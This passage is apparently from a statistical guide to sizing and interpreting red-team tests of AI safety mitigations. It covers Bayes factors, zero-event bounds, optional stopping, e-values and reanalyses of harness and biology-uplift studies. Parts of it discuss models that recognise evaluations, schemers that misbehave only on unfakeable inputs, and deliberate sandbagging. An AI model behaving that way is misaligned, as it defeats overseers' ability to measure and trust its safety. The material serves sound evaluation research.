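| 100,000 | 0.0046% | 0.0014% |

With 520 prompts and a 1% baseline, a result with no successes favours a halved success rate over an unchanged one by 13.7 to 1. One success would still leave the odds at 6.8 to 1 in favour of the halving, because about five would be expected at the old rate. At a 0.1% baseline, no successes favours the halving by only 1.3 to 1, and one success makes the odds 1.5 to 1 against it. A single success is stronger evidence against larger claimed reductions. On its own, it counts 10 to 1 against a 90% reduction, and it refutes complete elimination if the judge was right. At rates this low, false alarms can easily outnumber real successes, so someone should read every flagged output and try to reproduce it.

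The inputs are less certain than the arithmetic, which anyone can check and for which Kaur claims no mathematical novelty. The harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates, and another team might set the ceiling far from 100,000. The paper is also a single-author preprint. Its calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. With the design effect of 3.4 from the earlier clustering example, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and the factor falls from 13.7 to about 2.2.

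### When nobody knows the baseline

Suppose instead that the team has to measure both rates, and none of the 520 prompts it runs on each system succeeds. A fall from 1% to 0.5% predicts this result almost exactly as well as a shared rate of 0.75% does, so the Bayes factor is 0.997. The same result on the protected system gave a Bayes factor of 13.7 when the team already knew that about five of the 520 prompts would have succeeded on the old system.

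Kaur estimates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per arm for 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 4,670 per arm with a two-sided test. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts, has a power of 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. Even the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined, with 2,100 items, reaches only 59.3%. (That one consists of multiple-choice questions and another measures excessive refusals, so they are not all tests of the same thing.)

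The table listed 458 trials, while this comparison needs 7,358 across the two arms. Part of the difference comes from whether the team already knows the baseline attack success rate. Knowing it reduces the number of attacks needed by about three-quarters, as it does at higher success rates, because the team can skip one arm and roughly halve the other.

Most of the remaining gap arises because all 458 attacks have to fail. If the mitigation halves a 1% success rate, that will happen 10% of the time. If the mitigation does nothing, it will happen 1% of the time, so a result with no successful attacks gives a Bayes factor of 10. A team that wants an 80% chance of reaching that factor needs about 2,700 attacks if the baseline rate is known, and about 5,700 *per arm* by Pawel and Held's formula if it isn't. Kaur's 3,679 is lower because a 5% significance test is easier to pass than a Bayes factor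 of 10. I would use the 458 to interpret a result with no successful attacks, and the larger numbers to plan a trial.

The smaller numbers apply only if the baseline is known quite well. Five successes in 500 attacks give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Across that interval, the number of clean trials needed for a factor of 10 ranges from about 1,400 at the low end to about 200 at the high end.

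### The rule of three

Teams without a baseline often report an upper bound on the protected system's rate instead. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Because −ln 0.05 is about 3, the 95% upper bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no complications. For red teams, 0 successes in 520 attacks give an exact upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, and 0 in 40 give 7.2%.

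With no failures in ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses a rule that gives an AI agent more autonomy after ten clean approvals, and points out that ten trials can't distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

A bound of 0.57% does not show that the true rate is near zero. If the rate were 0.1%, a 520-prompt test would still record no successful attacks 59% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. The bound also applies to one attack at a time. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of a 0.5% failure rate per action, which means a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions.

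The bound also doesn't cover attacks unlike those in the test. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the harm comes from a kind of request that real users make constantly but the test almost never includes, so a clean test is compatible with any rate in deployment. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Ordinary queries are not attacks, though, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than this suggests.

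An upper bound does not show that the mitigation improved anything. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a similar medical example. An old contrast agent is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, so the new agent could be much worse. The Bayes factor for a halved risk against an unchanged one is 1.13.

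With so little evidence, the prior largely determines the conclusion. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior whose average is the old agent's risk and which carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. The 167 clean cases then lower the expected risk from 0.15% to 0.022%, which looks like a sevenfold improvement. If the prior has the same average but the weight of 5,000 patients, the expected risk only falls to 0.145%. Supposedly neutral priors don't solve this, because the common ones give very different results when there are no events. They also put half their probability on risks above 50%, though nobody believes the risk is that high.

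A cautious estimate of one quantity can also make an estimate calculated from it overconfident. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave a cautious upper bound on the test's false-positive rate, and using that bound put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%. Using the expected false-positive rate instead put it at 5.3%, almost three times as high.

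A red team can make the same mistake with a baseline. Suppose none of 520 attacks on the old system succeeded, so the team cautiously assumes a success rate of 0.57%. The protected system then survives 2,000 attacks, and the team calculates a Bayes factor of about 300 in favor of the mitigation having halved the rate. If the old rate was really 0.01%, the correct factor is 1.1. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare interventions can lead to incoherent assessments like this one.

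### Better attacks instead of more attacks

The formula for a clean result works for any attack procedure, including a week-long campaign by an expert, if p1 and p2 are the procedure's success rates under the two hypotheses:

BF10 = [(1 − p2) / (1 − p1)]^n.

Kaur uses "discrimination" to mean the evidence that one failed trial provides. In the earlier example of a campaign whose success rate is either 90% or 10%, one failure gives a Bayes factor of 9, two give 81, and three give 729. If the success rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, it takes about 4,400 failures with no successes to reach a factor of 9.

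The comparison slightly favors the campaign, because a fall from 90% to 10% is a much larger effect than a halving. But if the mitigation only halves the campaign's success rate, from 90% to 45%, one failure still gives a factor of 0.55 / 0.10 = 5.5. The advantage comes mainly from the high success rate on the old system, which makes a failure unlikely if nothing has changed. I think this is the best option for a team that can run only a few dozen trials, as long as its threat model includes the stronger attack. The result then measures how well the mitigation resists capable attackers, which may differ from its effect on the rare failures that ordinary users encounter.

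To interpret a clean result, the team needs the campaign's success rates against both a risky system and an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together give a Bayes factor of 7.6, less than one failure of the more discriminating campaign.

To measure how often its attacks succeed against a system with the harmful behaviour, a red team needs a positive control, a system known to have that behaviour. In a mitigation test, the obvious choice is the unprotected system. If the attacks rarely succeed against that system either, their failure against the protected one is little evidence that the mitigation works. The team can then try to build a control, for example by training a copy of the model to produce the harm. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks on them succeed.

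The control needs a reasonable number of trials too. If the campaign beats it 9 times out of 10, a flat prior on the success rate gives a 2 in 12 chance that the next campaign fails, rather than the observed 1 in 10. This lowers the Bayes factor for one failed campaign from 9 to 5.4.

The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a system known to be acceptable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows one way to get such a system. The study examined methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests, and it included three harmless models built with odd habits that might arouse suspicion. One of them, Baobab, overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, as one of the underperforming models did, so a detection method that flagged Baobab was reacting to those habits.

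A mitigation test also needs harmless requests because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, a screen that refuses everything would also have a perfect record against attacks. The paper's screening system for genetic design refused none of 288 legitimate research requests, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on the rate of wrongful refusals.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that if a model detects a test, it could behave well because of that, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. The test could therefore understate or overstate how often attacks succeed in use.

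Models are recognizing evaluations more often, at least in one family. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that AISI asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the newer model mentioned being tested less often without prompting, in 2.3% of cases compared with 11.0%. A red team that searches transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming less common.

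It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

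Even a small chance of this kind of deception limits how strongly a clean result can favour H1. Suppose that if H0 is true and the mitigation did nothing, there is a 10% chance that the model will recognise the test and behave well throughout. A clean result then has a probability of at least 10% under H0. Its probability under H1 can't exceed 100%, so BF10 can't exceed 10, however many prompts of the same kind are used.

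*Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar argument about schemers, models that secretly try to subvert their developers' safety measures. It describes a developer who wants to block 95% of schemers but only 10% of other models, which requires a Bayes factor of about 20 against scheming. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time provides a factor of 9, and Redwood Research guesses that a clean red-team result provides something more like 2. A schemer might misbehave only on inputs that nobody could have faked, or on a tiny, arbitrary share of inputs that a test would probably miss. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and they concern a model that is actively hiding something. For an ordinary filter, I would worry much more about the baseline and the choice of attacks.

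A positive control only partly solves the problem, because the real system may recognise the test when the control doesn't. The success rate measured on the control is then too high, and the clean result looks like stronger evidence than it is.

### Ways around the boundary

Kaur says the boundary would move if someone found a way to elicit rare harms that scales better than ordinary sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, come close for the responses to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and count harmless outputs as zero. The average weight estimates the original model's rate of harmful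 outputs. If half the samples are harmful and each harmful one is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report estimating rates of about this size from 500 samples, and matching the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also found that sampling one response per request can miss harmful behavior. On 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of these may be judging errors, since even a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe responses would flag 63% of safe requests. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it estimates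 a rate for each prompt but doesn't find new prompts. Even innocent rewording changed the rates by orders of magnitude. A developer could still use the method to compare a model before and after safety training, but the weighted estimates are not binomial counts, so the Bayes factor formulas here don't apply to them directly.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look at how risk varies across prompts instead. They estimate how likely each tested prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of prompts rises. They use this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested.

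A team can divide an agent's long task into milestones and start the agent several times from each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would put the 97.5% upper bound on its success rate at 8.8%. If success at each milestone has its own fixed probability, forty failures spread over the four milestones lower that bound to about 1 in 16,600, because the agent has to pass all four.

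That bound applies to a single uninterrupted run, but an agent in use can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can guarantee that the agent's chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 milestone attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. One hidden cause that made every milestone easy at once would break that assumption, and the test can't detect it.

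Software engineers face even lower target rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion clean runs. It instead proposes analysing the code symbolically and sampling only the inputs that the analysis does not cover. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, but for harms below the boundary, Kaur similarly advises stating that clean results cannot certify the system at any feasible scale and naming the other evidence that the safety claim relies on.

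## Stopping early or adding trials

The sample sizes so far assume that a team fixes the number of attacks, runs them all and then calculates the Bayes factor. In practice, red teams see results as they arrive. Someone will want to stop and ship the mitigation if the first dozen attacks fail, or to run twenty more attacks if the trial ends with a Bayes factor of 6.

The one-arm test compares a known baseline attack success rate of 30% with half that rate, 15%. Each blocked attack multiplies the Bayes factor by 1.21 and each successful attack multiplies it by 0.5, so twelve blocked attacks in a row bring it to 10.3. The result is the same whether the team planned twelve attacks or sixty, because the likelihood doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

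Checking the Bayes factor after every attack makes an ineffective mitigation more likely to appear to work by chance. If the mitigation does nothing, the factor is 10 or more after 40 attacks in 2.4% of trials, but it reaches 10 at some point during those attacks in 6.5% of trials.

### A limit on misleading results

If a mitigation has no effect, the Bayes factor in its favor has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k, no matter how often the team checks the results. The proof takes three steps.

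First, find the average multiplier when the null is true. Then 70% of attacks fail and 30% succeed, so the average is

0.70 × (0.85 / 0.70) + 0.30 × (0.15 / 0.30) = 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.

The null's probabilities cancel, leaving H1's, which add up to 1. This happens with any alternative, as long as the null gives an exact probability for every result.

Second, the factor behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its average after the next attack always equals its current value. If the number of rounds is limited, no rule for when to quit a fair game changes the average winnings, so the average factor when the team stops is also 1.

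Third, suppose the team stops when the factor reaches k, or at some maximum number of attacks. If q is the share of trials that reach k, those trials contribute at least q × k to the average. The other trials contribute at least zero, because a Bayes factor is never negative. Therefore q × k is at most 1, and q is at most 1/k. This holds however large the maximum is, so the bound also covers a trial with no maximum.

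Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, call this result Ville's inequality and point out that it holds even if the analyst doesn't know the stopping rule, for instance when testing stopped because the money ran out. The bound is nearly exact in the 30% example, where between 8% and 10% of useless mitigations would eventually reach a factor of 10 if the number of attacks had no maximum. P-values have no such bound, so a team that recalculates one after every attack and never stops testing will eventually get a value below 0.05, even if the mitigation does nothing.

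### When the baseline is unknown

The proof needs a null hypothesis that gives the exact probability of the next result. In a two-arm trial, H0 is that both systems have the same rate, but it doesn't specify that rate, so the Bayes factor averages over a prior for it. The game is then fair on average over that prior, but it may favour the mitigation at the true rate.

With flat priors and one attack on each system, BF10 is 0.75 if the two results agree and 1.5 if they differ. If both systems share a rate p, the average BF10 is 0.75 + 1.5 × p(1 − p), which is 0.76 at a rate of 1% and about 1.13 at 50%. After 40 attacks on each system, the average is 0.92 at a shared rate of 22.5% and 1.8 at 50%. At 50%, the same argument therefore shows only that misleading factors of 10 or more occur in at most 18% of fixed-size trials, instead of 10%. The true error rate is much lower, but the proof no longer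 covers a team that stops whenever it likes.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, explain that the bound survives an unknown quantity in the null only in special cases, such as the unknown standard deviation in a common test of means. A shared success rate is not one of them.

An e-value restores the guarantee. It is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 under *every* version of the null. To compute one for two proportions, Turner and colleagues pick an exact rate for each arm and compare each result with what the average of those two rates predicts. For rates of 30% and 15%, the average is 22.5%, and each pair of attacks, one on each system, gives one of four multipliers:

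| Result of the pair | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unprotected system falls | (0.30 / 0.225) × (0.85 / 0.775) | 1.46 |
| Neither falls | (0.70 / 0.775) × (0.85 / 0.775) | 0.99 |
| Both fall | (0.30 / 0.225) × (0.15 / 0.225) | 0.89 |
| Only the protected system falls | (0.70 / 0.775) × (0.15 / 0.225) | 0.60 |

To see why this works, suppose both systems have the same rate θ. The average multiplier is 0.903 + 0.430θ for the unprotected system and 1.097 − 0.430θ for the protected one. Both are positive and they add up to 2, so their product can't exceed 1, whatever θ is. The rest of the proof is unchanged, provided the team stops only after complete pairs.

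Multiplying these numbers over the invented trial gives 6.1, the same factor by which the data favoured the halving hypothesis over the sceptic's shared rate of 22.5%. If the team ran its attacks in pairs, the 1/k guarantee holds for every other shared rate too. The team can also add pairs. If 20 more produce 6 successes on the unprotected system and 3 on the protected one, they contribute a factor of 1.9 and bring the total to 11.7. The trial's p-value of 0.056 can't be extended like this, because it is valid only if the team planned to stop at 40 attacks per arm.

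Choosing the wrong rates slows the test down, but the guarantee still holds. A team that has no good guess can estimate the rates from earlier pairs and update them before each new pair. In simulations by Turner and colleagues, this version needed about as many observations on average as Fisher's exact test, a classical test with a fixed sample size. It needed considerably fewer when the researchers specified the effect size correctly.

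Turner and colleagues also reanalysed SWEPIS, a Swedish trial of when to induce labour. The investigators stopped it early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the 41-week group. Fisher's test gives p = 0.015, but it treats those numbers as fixed in advance, which they were not. Turner and colleagues did not have the order of events, so they tried 1,000 random orders. An e-value that used earlier data on stillbirths passed 20 before the sixth death in all of them.

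A red team that runs the same attacks on both systems can avoid the problem without a special e-value. Under the null, each discordant attack, meaning one that succeeds against only one system, has a 50% chance of favoring either system, so the original proof applies. This holds even if some attacks are harder than others, or if the team chooses the next attack after seeing the last result, as long as both systems start fresh on each attack.

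AI evaluators have turned to e-values for that flexibility. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes red teaming as the extreme case of adaptive testing and proposes an e-value framework that allows any sampling scheme and any stopping rule. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same mathematics to language-model benchmarks, where each label costs money and the evaluator wants to stop once the estimate is good enough. It measures the average loss of one fixed model rather than comparing a system with and without a mitigation.

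### A stopping plan

A usable plan has a minimum number of attacks, a maximum and two thresholds. For a known baseline of 30% and a predicted halving, it could read: "We will run at least 20 attacks and at most 60. From the twentieth onwards, we will stop if the Bayes factor reaches 10 for a halving or 10 for no effect. If we reach 60, we will report the factor and call the result inconclusive." Exact calculation gives these results:

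| | If the mitigation halves the rate | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in favour of a halving | 83% | 7% |
| Stops in favour of no effect | 5% | 83% |
| Reaches 60 attacks undecided | 12% | 10% |
| Average number of attacks | 33 | 32 |

A fixed-size trial needs at least 67 attacks for 80% power, so the plan halves the average number of attacks. However, a useless mitigation is more likely to pass under the plan than in a fixed trial of 67 attacks, where it passes about 2% of the time.

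A saving of this size is typical. Schönbrodt, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2017) found in *Sequential hypothesis testing with Bayes factors* that stopping at a preset Bayes factor typically required samples 50% to 70% smaller than those for an optimal classical test, with the same or a lower rate of wrong conclusions. They compared the means of two groups, where the 1/k bound holds. De Heide and Grünwald warn against assuming that the result carries over to two proportions.

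The minimum sample size keeps lucky early results from ending the trial and gives the team time to notice if the judge is misreading outputs. The thresholds for approving and dropping a mitigation can differ, as they can in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026), so a team can set a lower one for dropping it.

When testing reaches the maximum number of attacks, the report should give the counts and the Bayes factor as they stand. For example, 12 successes in 60 attacks give a factor of 2.7. The team may later raise the maximum and continue testing, because the 1/k bound doesn't depend on the maximum, but it should disclose the change.

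Early stopping also exaggerates the effect. If the true attack success rate with the mitigation is 15%, the tests that stop in its favour show an average rate of 11%. The developer should not report 11% as the new rate.

Some teams can't check the results after every attack, perhaps because people judge the outputs in batches. For these teams, Kelter's software offers a two-stage design with one interim look, which can stop testing only for futility, meaning that the mitigation seems useless. The software first finds a sufficient fixed sample size, then searches for the interim point that minimises the average number of trials when the null is true.

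If a one-arm trial plans 81 attacks, it can stop after 40 if the Bayes factor favours no effect by at least 3 to 1, which requires at least 10 successful attacks. This rule stops 80% of trials of useless mitigations early and lowers their average length from 81 attacks to 48. It also stops 7% of trials in which the mitigation halves the attack success rate, but most of those would have failed to detect the effect anyway, so power drops by only about 2 percentage points.

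### What counts as an error

The same data give the same Bayes factor under the plan as in a trial of fixed size, but useless mitigations pass more often under the plan. Statisticians disagree about whether that is a fault.

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. In their repeat of his simulation, de Heide and Grünwald run 20,000 experiments with a true null and 20,000 with effects drawn from H1's prior. Each experiment stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. If the odds are accurate, then among experiments that end with odds of 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis should have produced 3.5 times as many as the other. It did, with or without early stopping. Rouder would count a mismatch between the stated odds and this observed ratio as an error.

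de Heide and Grünwald accept the result but question the prior. Real effects don't come from a default prior, which analysts often choose for convenience. As a test of sincerity, they offer a bet based on Jeffreys' prior for a single proportion. This prior makes a rate within one point of 0% or 100% about ten times as probable as one between 49% and 51%. Anyone who believes it should accept 11 cents if the rate is extreme in return for paying 100 cents if it is near the middle. Most of the Bayesians they asked, all of them willing to test hypotheses with this prior, declined.

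They therefore also simulate effects of a fixed size. In one experiment, the rates are 50% in both groups under the null, and 45% and 55% under the alternative. With 100 observations per group, the reported odds roughly match how often each hypothesis produced them, but with early stopping they no longer do.

The stopping plan has the same weakness. If the mitigation lowers the rate only from 30% to 27%, the trial has a 14% chance of stopping in favour of a halving, compared with 7% if the mitigation does nothing. A report of "at least 10 to 1" is therefore only 2-to-1 evidence for this small improvement over none. The same report from a fixed trial of 67 attacks would be about 3-to-1 evidence, so most of the gap between the reported and actual strength of evidence comes from testing the wrong effect size, and stopping early widens it.

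The third kind of error is the classical false positive, approving a mitigation that does nothing. The 1/k bound limits how often this happens. Rouder objects to judging Bayesian methods by this standard, but a developer who tests dozens of filters a year has good reason to care about the error rate, since it determines how many useless filters end up in the product. With a fully specified null or an e-value, the developer doesn't have to choose between Bayesian and frequentist standards, because the bound holds whatever anyone believes about the prior.

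### Changes the bound does not cover

The one-arm guarantee assumes that a useless mitigation would leave every attack with a 30% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Suppose the team runs out of strong attacks and switches to weaker ones that succeed 10% of the time with or without the mitigation. The factor then typically rises by about 11% per attack and reaches 10 after about 22 attacks, even though the mitigation does nothing. Switching to a judge that misses more harmful outputs has the same effect. If the team works from a fixed list, it should randomise the order, because otherwise the weakest attacks may come first and end the trial. When attacks come in families, the team should also model the clustering and stop only between families.

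Changing the alternative midway is just as bad if the team then recalculates the factor for results it has already seen. With an e-value, the team can revise its predicted rates for *future* pairs, because it fixes each multiplier before seeing that pair's result.

Testing many mitigations and reporting the best one also defeats the guarantee. If a team applies the stopping plan separately to ten useless filters, at least one has a 51% chance of reaching a factor of 10. Clinical trials with several treatments have the same problem. *Bayesian Optimal Phase II design with optimised stopping boundaries and response-adaptive randomisation* (2025) holds the family-wise error rate, the probability that any treatment passes when none works, at 10%. A red team can keep its own rate to 10% by multiplying the threshold by the number of mitigations. Each of the ten filters then needs a factor of 100,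 and the chance that any useless one passes is at most 10 × 1/100, or 10%.

That threshold is hard to reach with a few dozen attacks. If the team only wants to know whether *any* of the filters works, it can average their e-values, because if each has a mean of at most 1, so does their average. One filter with a factor of 40 and nine with 0.5 give an average of about 4.5, which is much weaker evidence than the 40. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also uses e-values, to choose among many configurations of a trained model when the results so far determine what to test next.

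A Bayesian can instead account for the number of candidates in the prior odds. If the team expects one filter in ten to work, each filter starts at odds of 1 to 9, and a Bayes factor of 10 raises the probability that it works to only 53%. Readers can make either adjustment only if the report lists every mitigation the team tried.

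## Checking published results against intervals and classical tests

Some recent studies published counts exact enough to calculate a Bayes factor, although the researchers used other methods. We calculated all the Bayes factors below from those counts. We used flat priors unless noted otherwise, partly to show where they mislead.

### A defence tested on the same attacks

A harness is software around an AI agent that checks or blocks what the agent does with its tools. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA and five universities used an AI system to design a harness for each combination of five models and three domains (file systems, finance and telecommunications). For each combination, they then ran 70 attack tasks that they had kept out of the design process, once without the harness and once with it. Of 1,050 attacks in each condition, 479 succeeded without a harness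 and 105 succeeded with one.

Because both conditions used the same tasks, Li and colleagues used McNemar's test. This is the classical counterpart of the paired Bayes factor and uses the same discordant attacks, those that succeeded in only one condition. Here are four of the fifteen cells and the pooled result:

| Model and domain | Succeeded only without / only with the harness | Fall in success rate, in points (95% interval) | McNemar p | BF10 | BF+0 |
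|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, file systems | 7 / 0 | 10.0 (1.9 to 17.6) | 0.016 | 16 | 32 |
| GLM-5, finance | 10 / 2 | 11.4 (1.3 to 21.0) | 0.039 | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 1 / 0 | 1.4 (−3.3 to 6.1) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, telecommunications | 1 / 1 | 0 (−5.4 to 5.4) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All fifteen cells | 385 / 11 | 35.6 (32.5 to 38.6) | 2 × 10^−78 | 5 × 10^95 | 1 × 10^96 |

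The p-values come from the paper. We calculated the intervals with Bonett and Price's method, which Arawjo recommends for paired yes-or-no results.

The pooled result leaves no doubt that the harnesses stopped attacks from this set. Its p-value comes from a large-sample approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 10^−98, but the difference wouldn't change any decision. The GLM-5 finance cell is closer to what a small red team would see. The paper marks its p-value of 0.039 with the same asterisk as p-values below one in a billion. But the Bayes factor is only 4.8, so someone who started at even odds should still assign a 17% probability to the harness having had no effect in this cell.

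The same cell shows why the discordant counts matter. The success rate fell from 15 in 70 to 7 in 70, but the paper's 95% intervals for the two rates, 13.4% to 32.4% and 4.9% to 19.2%, overlap, so a reader comparing them by eye might conclude that the difference was noise. Treating the two sets of 70 results as independent gives a p-value of 0.063 and a BF10 of 0.83, slightly in favour of no effect. Accounting for the pairing raises BF10 to 4.8, which readers can calculate only because Li and colleagues published the numbers of discordant attacks.

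In the two cells with a p-value of 1.00, Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly every attack without a harness, which left only one or two successful attacks for the harness to prevent. Those p-values are therefore not evidence that the harnesses are useless. Bayes factors of 1.0 and 0.67 show how weak the evidence is more clearly than "not significant" does.

### What the pooled result assumes

A Bayes factor of 5 × 10^95 assumes that the 396 discordant pairs are independent, but they aren't, because the 1,050 pairs come from 210 tasks, each run on five models. If the five models always gave the same result on a task, there would be about a fifth as many independent discordant pairs, roughly 77 against 2, and the Bayes factor would be about 2 × 10^18, which is far smaller but just as convincing.

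The choice of unit matters more when the claim reaches beyond these tasks. Li and colleagues present a method for making harnesses, and a developer who wants to use it on a new model or in a new domain needs to know whether the *next* harness will work. We can count each harness, model or domain as a single trial and record only whether attacks became less successful:

| Unit | Success rate fell / rose | BF10 |
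|---|---|---|
| Attack task on one model | 385 / 11 | 5 × 10^95 |
| Harness | 14 / 0, with one tie | 1,092 |
| Model | 5 / 0 | 5.3 |
| Domain | 3 / 0 | 2.0 |

This analysis is deliberately crude. It ignores the size of each fall, so it understates the evidence. A hierarchical model would do better, but three domains would still be a small sample. I am confident that the method produces harnesses that reduce attacks in these three settings, but much less confident that it would do so for a medical or legal agent.

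Li and colleagues say that their tests don't account for randomness in the design process or in the models. The design process could add substantial variation. When they kept the protected model fixed and changed only the AI system that designed the harnesses, the average attack success rate across the three domains ranged from 5.2% to 17.6%.

Pooling also hides which model improved. Only 10 of the 396 discordant pairs come from Sonnet 4.6. For a developer who uses that model, the relevant counts are its own, 9 against 1, which give a Bayes factor of 9.3. Most of that evidence comes from the file-system tasks.

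### A defence that made no visible difference

The same study tested CaMeL, an earlier defence designed for any model. In finance with DeepSeek V4-Flash, 43 of 70 attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 45 of 70 with it. With flat priors, the data favour no effect by 4.7 to 1. With the default prior on the log odds ratio, a large-sample approximation gives about 2.9 to 1. Both Bayes factors modestly support no effect.

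The test conditions were not ideal for CaMeL. Li and colleagues adapted it to their own test environment, and half of the attacks were harmful requests from the user, while CaMeL was built to stop harmful instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. It did much better with GLM-5 on file systems, where successful attacks fell from 35 of 70 to 13.

The paper doesn't give discordant counts for CaMeL, so readers can't calculate the paired factor. Totals of 43 and 45 could come from two discordant attacks, which would give a paired factor of 1.3 to 1 in favour of a change, or from 52, which would give 5.6 to 1 in favour of no effect. The factor of 4.7 is therefore a rough substitute for the paired factor, which the researchers could calculate from their records.

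### A trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* has the same two-arm design and a much lower success rate, though it tests no mitigation. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models available in summer 2025. The main outcome was whether a person completed three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

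The paper reports a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and a one-sided p-value of 0.759. A Bayes factor could make the result look much more decisive:

| What AI help is supposed to do | Odds for no effect |
|---|---|
| Anything, with a flat prior on each rate | 9.8 |
| Multiply the odds of success by 2.9, as the researchers had planned for | 5.7 |
| Raise the rate from 4% to 8%, compared with 6% in both arms | 2.6 |
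| Change the log odds ratio, with the default prior | about 1.7 |

As in the aspirin trial, the factor of 9.8 in favor of no difference mostly reflects the flat priors, which put most of their weight on differences much larger than the one observed (5.2% against 6.6%). So although it is just short of the usual threshold for strong evidence, it doesn't show that AI help makes no difference.

The third row tests whether AI help doubled the success rate. If it raised the rate from 4% to 8%, we would expect about 3 people to succeed without AI and 6 with it. If the rate was 6% in both arms, we would expect between 4 and 5 in each. In the trial, 5 people succeeded without AI and 4 with it. The factor is only 2.6 because the two predictions differ by only a couple of people in each arm, and differences that small often occur by chance.

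The intervals show the same ambiguity. Our 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI help to 6.9 points higher, which rules out the rise of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for. But the interval for the ratio still includes a rise to 2.6 times the rate without AI. Anyone worried about AI helping novices do dangerous work would care about the ratio, and the trial provides little evidence about it.

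The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have produced about 14 and 31 successes. Their sample was large enough to detect that difference, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. They later calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. A red team also risks low power when it bases its sample size on a guess about how often attacks will succeed.

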